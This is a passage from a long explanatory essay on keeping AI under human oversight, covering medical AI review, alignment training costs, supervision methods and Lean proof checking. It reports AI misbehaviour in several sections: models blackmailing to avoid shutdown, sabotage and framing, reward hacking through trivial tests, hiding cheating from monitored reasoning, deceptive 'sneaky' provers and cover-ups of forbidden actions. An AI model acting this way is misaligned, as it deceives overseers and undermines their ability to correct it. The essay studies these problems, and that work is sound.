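The trial compares radiologists who have AI support with radiologists who don't. No group had AI read the scans alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. They did filter its results heavily. In an interim analysis, they called back 2.2% of women for further tests, while the AI gave about 12% of scans its top score. An AI working alone would presumably use a stricter cut-off, but the trial didn't test one.

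Other studies have compared AI with single radiologists on old scans. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system detected 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 British mammograms, against 43.7% for the first radiologist, with slightly more false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system detected 68.3% of cancers and the first radiologist 68.6%. These comparisons leave out the second radiologist and the discussion of doubtful cases. The evidence on replacing radiologists with AI is much weaker than the evidence on giving them AI to use, which includes a large randomised trial.

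### MAI-DxO

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the test in an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for, and makes up plausible results for tests the patient's real doctors never ran. Another model grades the diagnosis.

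MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the possible diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful tests, and one checks the group's work for consistency.

On the difficult cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Dmytro Sizov (2026) of the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA points out that the physicians worked alone, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases. In another study in *Science*, a language model beat doctors at giving second opinions on a diagnosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, raised the related objection that this is a narrower job than treating patients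 in real time.

None of the groups in Microsoft's reported results combined a doctor with MAI-DxO, so the study gives no direct evidence on whether a doctor should review the system's diagnoses. But its results can be used to estimate the most a review could achieve. Out of 100 difficult cases, MAI-DxO gets 17 wrong. If doctors would have solved 36% of those and always knew when they were right, they would correct about six. Overruling 7.4% of the system's 83 correct answers would cancel that gain. On the emergency cases, doctors could correct about nine out of 100, and overruling about 12% of the correct answers would cancel the gain. Even these estimates are generous to the doctors, because cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder for people too.

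Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to Park Jung-min (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24. The study would be most useful if some doctors worked with the AI system and the researchers also recorded what the system would have decided alone.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Doctors can also fail by following the AI when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Real screening systems make far fewer mistakes, so the experiment shows that AI can mislead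 radiologists, but not how often it does in practice.

An AI that misses a cancer can lead the radiologist using it to miss the cancer too. In a small study of ten British screening readers, the median reader working without an AI system found 71% of the cancers the system had missed, but only 39% when working with it. How much a reviewer catches when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors they will catch when working with it.

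Better AI makes this harder to fix. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of their result. In their model, an employer cannot see how hard a reviewer works and pays according to whether the final answers are right. If the AI is wrong with probability p and a careful reviewer catches a share q of its errors, careful work raises the chance of a right answer by only p·q. When checking a case costs the reviewer an effort worth k, a bonus for each right answer must be at least

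**k / (p·q)**

to make checking worthwhile.

Suppose checking takes $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, the bonus for a right answer must be $12.50. It must be $125 if the AI is wrong in one case out of 100, and $1,250 if it is wrong in one out of 1,000. The employer has to pay the bonus in nearly every case, because nearly every answer is right whether or not anybody checks. Yin and colleagues show that more complicated payments based on accuracy have the same problem, although the required pay may grow more slowly.

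The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways an organisation might respond: delay adopting the AI, rely on it without review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. There is some evidence that less reliable AI does keep people alert. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI.

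The paradox probably applies less strongly to doctors than to people paid by the task. Payments in Yin and colleagues' model cannot go below zero, but a doctor who misses a cancer can be sued. If the AI is wrong in one case out of 100, a $125 penalty for each missed error gives the same incentive as the $125 bonus, and a careful reviewer would pay only 25 cents per case on average. Doctors also care about their patients. However, Sánchez notes that the law is unsettled, so a doctor might be liable for rejecting good advice as well as for following bad advice. Penalties also do little to reduce fatigue, which affects programmers who approve an agent's commands too.

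As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them. If 2% of cases contain a planted error, a bonus of $62.50 for each one caught is enough to make careful checking worthwhile, and it costs $1 per case on average. The bonus and its average cost stay the same however reliable the AI becomes, although careful checking is worth less when there are fewer real errors to catch. The planted errors must look like the AI's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them and relax the rest of the time. A hospital would also have to remove each one before it could affect a patient. But planted errors would let the hospital continuously measure how many errors its doctors catch, which few hospitals do.

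### Losing the skill to check

Doctors who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

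Sánchez calls this an early signal, which seems right. Nobody randomly assigned the procedures, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. For example, if doctors began using AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer. The study adjusted for some of these differences and still found a decline. But it covers only one country and three months in each period, and it does not show whether the loss lasts. Sánchez searched for other direct evidence and found none.

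The decline, if real, has to be weighed against the benefit of using the AI. In two randomised trials, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If doctors gain 9 to 14 percentage points with the AI on and lose six with it off, they find more adenomas overall as long as they use it in more than about 30 to 40% of procedures. The loss matters more for human control than for the total number of adenomas found, because a hospital can't safely switch off a faulty system if its doctors have forgotten how to work without it, and doctors who can no longer find adenomas themselves will not notice when the AI misses them.

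The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. If doctors did a tenth of their colonoscopies without AI and kept their old skill, the share of procedures in which they found an adenoma would be about one percentage point lower than if they always used AI. Hospitals would have to weigh that drop in detection against the skill doctors keep, and nobody appears to have tested how much practice is enough to keep it.

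### Putting people where they help most

A hospital can reduce the work of review by asking doctors to check only the cases the AI marks as uncertain. To continue the MAI-DxO example, suppose the system marks 30 of the 100 difficult cases as uncertain, and these include 14 of its 17 errors. Doctors correct 36% of the errors they review but wrongly overrule 10% of the correct answers. If they review every case, they correct about six errors and introduce about eight, so the results get worse. If they review only the 30 uncertain cases, they correct about five errors and introduce fewer than two, with less than a third of the work. The numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on the AI marking the cases it is likely to get wrong.

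Mammography offers evidence for a similar method. The Swedish trial saved labour by giving a second reader only to the most suspicious scans, but a person still read every scan. The Norwegian data suggest that a screening programme could leave low-scoring scans unread. Scans with scores from 1 to 5 made up 54% of the sample but contained only 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Leaving those scans unread would have saved more than half of the work and missed 1.6% of those cancers. Researchers calculated the scores on old scans from a sample with extra cancer cases, so the result justifies a trial but not yet a change in practice.

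Better AI makes it easier to sort scans by risk, which counteracts the growing effort that vigilance requires. An older version of the mammography software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Radiologists can therefore concentrate on a small group of scans where cancers are relatively common. But the newer version was no better at flagging cancers that surfaced between screenings. It gave the top score to fewer than half of those, so a programme that relied on the scores alone would still miss many of the cancers that radiologists miss today.

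Some screening already works without a specialist reading each image. In a trial with 900 diabetes patients, an AI system checked for eye damage by itself and met its accuracy targets. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without eye damage.

Another method is to hide the AI's result until the doctors have formed their own opinions. In a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any scan the AI flagged as suspicious went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this method worked better than conventional reading. The AI can't mislead the first two readers, but it saves them no time. Google's researchers simulated a version in which the AI replaced the second reader, and estimated that it would cut reading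 time by 32% and find 17.7% more cancers.

The form of the AI's output may also matter. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image at a glance, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI helped doctors in mammography and colonoscopy but not with complex written cases, though no trial has tested the idea. Adding an explanation does not seem to be enough, since neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues think that giving people and AI separate parts of a task is more promising. Only three of the experiments they included had tried a fixed division of this kind, and the average result was positive but too uncertain to show much.

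Even a careful doctor cannot catch every kind of failure by reviewing single cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't notice the pattern. A hospital can find such problems by regularly comparing an AI system's predictions with what happened to a sample of patients. Google's researchers had to readjust their mammography system when they tried it at 12 British sites, because the new scans differed from the old ones. Such checks take little of a doctor's time and don't delay anyone's diagnosis.

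## Training models so that people can follow and correct their work

Doctors and other reviewers would work faster and catch more errors if AI systems showed their work in a form people could follow. Corrections would be easier if the systems reliably accepted them. Developers can train models for both, but a developer with rivals will want to know how much that training reduces a model's capability.

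### Human feedback

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of this cost in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time.

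But the training also made the model worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing text from GPT-3's original training data into the last stage, so that the model kept practising its old skills. These are the scores of the largest models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | With original text mixed in |
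|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The new mixture recovered only part of the loss on DROP, where the score without worked examples in the prompt had fallen from 27.5 to 13.1 and then rose to 15.2. Still, the contractors liked the answers as much as before, and training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on a small model, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-3. It failed even at 100 times the usual strength, so limiting the performance loss depended on finding the right technique and not just on training more gently.

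InstructGPT was easier to direct than GPT-3, but its work was not necessarily easier to check. A reward model learns to predict which answers contractors prefer, and a contractor who misses an error may rank a convincing wrong answer first.

### The tax on newer models

Some evidence on more recent models comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety training. Each agent worked on one problem at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, tested it and tried again. For each problem, the agents found a method that improved the safety scores while largely preserving the model's general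 abilities. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Anthropic also tried this on a commercial model, giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods. The best one closed 65% of the gap with just over 2,000 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training.

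These results show that a small tax is possible for some problems, but they don't measure the tax developers face in practice. The project rejected any method that noticeably lowered the capability scores, so the successful methods were bound to have a small measured tax. Anthropic acknowledges that other important abilities may have suffered, and that it didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also needed supervision, since a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts.

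To measure the whole alignment tax, a developer would have to train the same frontier model with and without alignment training and compare the two versions on a wide range of work. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Rewarding steps or answers

A developer can train a model to solve problems by rewarding the final answer (outcome supervision) or each step of the reasoning (process supervision). Process supervision seems better for human control, because it encourages reasoning that people have endorsed and shows them where a solution goes wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) tested whether process supervision also gives better results.

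Their experiment at OpenAI used MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and each of two reward models picked the solution it scored highest. One reward model was trained on whether final answers were correct, which a program could check. The other was trained on labels from people who marked individual steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They gave 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that looked convincing but reached a wrong answer, because labels on those solutions were the most useful for training.

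The process-supervised reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps, each rated 99% likely to be correct, scores about 90%. If the rating for one step drops to 30%, the score falls to about 27%, and a person can see which step to look at.

| How the solution was chosen | MATH problems solved | Newer science and mathematics exam questions solved |
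|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process-supervised reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The two large reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. Process supervision again gave better results. They concluded that it has a negative alignment tax, since the method that is easier to supervise also performs better.

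That conclusion doesn't account for the cost of the labels. If each label took 20 seconds and the labellers earned $30 an hour, 800,000 labels would cost about $133,000. A frontier developer can afford that, but it would have to pay again for each new kind of work. In mathematics, a program can check final answers almost for free. The experiment also tested only how well reward models choose between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use them to train the model that writes the solutions, although developers later made their largest gains by training such models. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that the two kinds of supervision gave similar final results on grade-school mathematics.

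Researchers soon found ways to produce step labels without people. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four methods that estimate a step's quality by sampling. Typically, the model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and a program counts how often it gets the right answer. If nine in ten attempts succeed from step three but only one in ten from step four, step four probably contains a mistake. This removes most of the labelling cost, but no person judges the steps, so the method favours steps that tend to lead to right answers, even if a person would reject the reasoning.

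### The turn to final answers

By early 2025 some developers were getting large gains from outcome supervision alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct answers and for following a simple format. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried process supervision and given it up. It found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge, and that a model in training learns to exploit the reward model.

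The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, which competed near the frontier, it added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

Models trained with outcome supervision can also score well while reasoning badly. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that they often reach correct answers to olympiad problems through unsound arguments. Its step-by-step checker looks for errors such as testing a few examples when the problem needs a general proof. A customer who needs only the final number may not care, but unsound reasoning matters much more when people use it to decide whether to trust the answer.

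The negative tax held for choosing between solutions but does not seem to have held for training models at scale, at least where a program can check the answers. Process supervision has a better chance in work such as legal advice or research planning, where final answers also take a lot of work to check. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an easy way to check the answer, judging a solution means finding its first mistake, so labelling the steps takes about as much work as labelling the outcome.

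Developers also have reason to be careful about rewarding a model's reasoning at all. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A developer that neither rewards nor penalises the reasoning may get messier text that reveals more about what the model is doing.

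### Learning to write for a weaker checker

Another approach is to reward a model directly for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. Training repeats three steps:

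1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, and these become training material for the next verifier.

As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no humans took part in the training. Training can therefore cost less, because a small model can replace expensive reviewers. But people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same process also produces a model that is good at deceiving them.

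After one round of training for checkability, the prover had gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely to get right answers. But its solutions were still almost as easy to check as those of the original weak model. People made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging solutions from the model trained purely for right answers as they did when judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

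Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on whether anyone checks the work. In an invented example, an opaque model solves 80 out of 100 problems and a checkable one solves 70. Reviewers catch 40% of the opaque model's errors and 80% of the checkable model's, which leaves 12 undetected errors from the opaque model and 6 from the checkable one. If detected errors do no harm, the checkable model is better when an undetected error does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If nobody reviews the answers, the opaque model is always better. Published test scores compare models without a reviewer, so the checkable model would look ten points worse on a leaderboard.

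A developer might avoid the loss by training one model to solve problems, for accuracy alone, and using a second to rewrite the solutions for readers. The rewritten solution would help people check whether the answer is right, but it might not describe how the first model reached it, so it would be less useful for finding out whether that model had some other aim.

### MONA

People may follow each step of a model's work and still miss harm that comes from how the steps fit together. Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025) addresses plans in which an early action looks harmless but sets up a later one that earns an undeserved reward.

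In one of its test environments, the model is given a description of a program, writes tests for it, and then writes the program. The model's reward depends on whether the program passes its own tests. The developer hopes for demanding tests and a correct program, but the model can earn the same reward with trivial tests and a faulty program.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for all the reward that follows it. Suppose the model's programs pass demanding tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time. Trivial tests then lead to more reward, so the model learns to write them even if nobody rewards them directly.

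MONA trains each step on

**r_I + r_A**

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The reward from the second step never flows back to the first. If the overseer gives demanding tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.1, the model learns to write demanding tests, even though its programs will fail them more often. In the second step it simply learns to write a program that passes the tests it has.

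In the experiment, ordinary training raised the reward but made the programs worse by the standard the developers cared about. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but it wrote better programs and avoided the trick with the tests. The tax is therefore positive if performance is measured by the training reward, but negative if it is measured by the quality of the finished programs.

MONA lowers performance when the overseer is short-sighted. Suppose an unusual set of tests would lead to correct programs 80% of the time, and the set the overseer prefers would do so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training with an accurate measure of correctness could find the better set by trial and error, but MONA will not, because it relies on the overseer's foresight. The model therefore doesn't learn any strategy whose value the overseer can't recognise in advance. Human approval limits a tool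 AI in a similar way, but MONA's limit applies during training and doesn't slow the finished model down.

MONA also leaves the model free to exploit mistakes in the reward within a single step. If the overseer likes long tests, the model will write long tests. *MONA* treats this as an easier problem than a scheme spread over many steps, because the overseer can look at one step and correct the reward, while a longer scheme may not be visible in any single step. The method looks most attractive for long tasks in which a good overseer can judge progress and a flawed final score is easy to exploit. It is least attractive for discovering strategies that people have not thought of, and AI developers hope to make a lot of money from such discoveries.

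### Does good behaviour carry over?

People cannot supervise an agent in every situation, so developers also want to train models that behave well in unfamiliar ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, after Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They traced the problem mainly to the safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat and did not carry over well when the models had tools and could act by themselves.

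Three tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well only reduced misbehaviour across the tests from 22% to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues got much better results by changing the reasons in the training examples. While generating the examples, they told Claude to be open, to follow the rules and to argue against unjust ones, but to leave the final decision to people. They then deleted these instructions and trained the model on the answers. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

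Another set of training examples achieved about the same result with one twenty-eighth as much data. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself has nothing to gain by misbehaving. They resemble the tests much less than the larger dataset does, yet the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

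In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of training on constitutional documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, though only on tasks meant to make the model harmless. These datasets are tiny by the standards of frontier training, so the computing power they require adds little to the tax. The research to find out which examples work is probably the expensive part.

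Training a model directly on a test can do more harm than good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero partly because Anthropic had trained it on similar dilemmas, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer in a hurry could get a reassuring score this way and lose its way of detecting the wider problem.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

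The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct kind of training carries over badly, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different sets of principles, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. The same examples of good behaviour can therefore teach different lessons, which helps explain why examples alone are unreliable.

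Lindsey's judgment about whether developers can rely on alignment training deserves more weight than the earlier results, because it covers newer models and real incidents. The earlier results come mostly from older, smaller models and a few fictional scenarios, but they do show that some cheap training generalizes much further than the rest. A developer could use such training to make harmful actions rarer, but would be unwise to remove the other checks on that basis.

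### When the cheaper design is harder to follow

The methods above are meant to make supervision easier, but progress in AI can also make it harder. Today's leading models do much of their hard reasoning in written text, which people and monitoring systems can read. The text also helps the models solve problems, so developers have had little reason to get rid of it.

This may be changing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company necessarily intended this, since a more capable model can do more reasoning without writing it out.

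Future models could do all their reasoning internally. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts, who disagree about whether such models will replace those that reason in text. If that happens, developers will lose one of their best sources of oversight. The institute concludes that newer methods, such as examining a model's internal activity directly, are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

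A tax can therefore appear without readable models getting any worse. Suppose a readable model and a hidden-reasoning model are equally accurate, but the hidden-reasoning model needs a quarter of the computing power. By Leike's measure, the tax on readability is 300%, up from zero before the hidden-reasoning model existed. Research that made readable reasoning twice as efficient would still leave a tax of 100%.

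The loss could also be gradual. UK AISI describes more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken, and notes that developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on. A company that measures every new model's speed and accuracy, but not how much of the model's reasoning people can follow, could give up some control without intending to.

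## Machine-checked proofs of mathematics and software

People don't need to follow a model's reasoning if they can reliably check its result. In mathematics and some kinds of software, a computer program can check a finished proof step by step, however the AI found it. People then have much less to review, so their review is less likely to hold up work that is otherwise fast.

### The ceiling that human review sets

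Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest speedup possible when only part of a job gets faster. If people account for a share h of the original time and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

**1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)**

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, including 10 hours of human review. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 20 times faster, that work takes 4.5 hours and the whole job takes 14.5 hours, a speedup of about 6.9 times. The speedup can't exceed 10 times however fast the AI becomes, because the review still takes 10 hours.

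| Human share of the original time | AI 20 times faster | AI 40 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 13.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 28.8 | 100 |

In this case, halving the time people spend on review speeds up the work more than doubling the AI's speed would. A developer in a race can do this by skipping half the review or by finding a way to review equally well in half the time.

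### How a proof checker works

Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing definitions, mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small part of the system, checks that each step of a proof follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel doesn't have to find the proof, and finding it is usually the hard part. De Moura adds in *Lean* (2026) that people can export a proof and check it with a separate program.

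The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on. Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took so much work that few mathematicians did it. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

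In the formula for a single check, Lean's catch rate for faulty steps is close to 100%, and it doesn't fall when nearly every proof Lean checks is correct. Lean raises no false alarms about complete, correct formal proofs, and each check takes only computing time. The AI models that review coding agents' commands are less reliable because they have to judge what a command will do and what the user wanted.

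Lean's kernel has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof, and an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find another. Running a second, independently written checker reduces this risk. A proof could also rely on an added axiom that assumes the result, but Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

### What a person still has to read

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean would accept a version written for all natural numbers a, b and c as well-formed. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false.

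Lean would at least reject any proof of that version. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that c is smaller than a, the theorem would be trivially true, because aⁿ alone would exceed cⁿ. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice that it wasn't Fermat's theorem.

The first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how little of a proof a person may need to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude's proof follows Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, which ran to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. A separate program confirmed that the statement Claude proved matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts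 check carefully. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Anthropic says Claude wrote about six billion tokens (pieces of text) for the proof. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost about $150,000. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Renting such a machine usually costs several dollars an hour.

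Other statements take far more reading. The statement alone of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and according to Xena, Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully.

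Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove, so people still need to read the definitions.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes this work at a company that builds cryptographic software. People spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of iterations. Reviewing a full cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean, but the company found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Claude sped up the review by building a document that shows each piece of code beside its English meaning.

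### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. A success rate of around 9% is tolerable if a machine can reject the failures. If the model had written a plausible but wrong proof for each remaining problem, and an expert needed 40 hours to find each mistake, rejecting those proofs would have taken about 80 person-years.

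Only about 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three that had none. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. We can't infer from three withdrawals in a day how many of the other 400 or so unchecked manuscripts contain errors, because experts had barely begun to read them.

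The manuscripts with Lean code also need some care. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38, the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but says in many cases nobody has done them yet.

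He has the impression that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formal proofs. If so, a company can skip even a check that requires few resources when waiting for it would delay an announcement. There is no sign that a particular rival caused the hurry, and an error in pure mathematics does little damage if someone corrects it quickly.

Mathematicians expect the manuscripts to take a long time to read. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), those advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, found most or all of the papers hard to read, even for experts. The commentator expects people to eventually understand the proofs, fix them where necessary and write clearer versions, but says each step will take time.

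In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale but oppose doing it as fast as possible. They warn that a poor effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. One reason for caution, suggested by the example of the finite simple groups, is that later proofs may depend on thousands of lines of definitions that nobody has read.

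### Proofs about software

Proofs can also show that a program does what its specification says. Engineers usually test software by running it on many inputs, but a proof can cover every input. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), took about 20 person-years.

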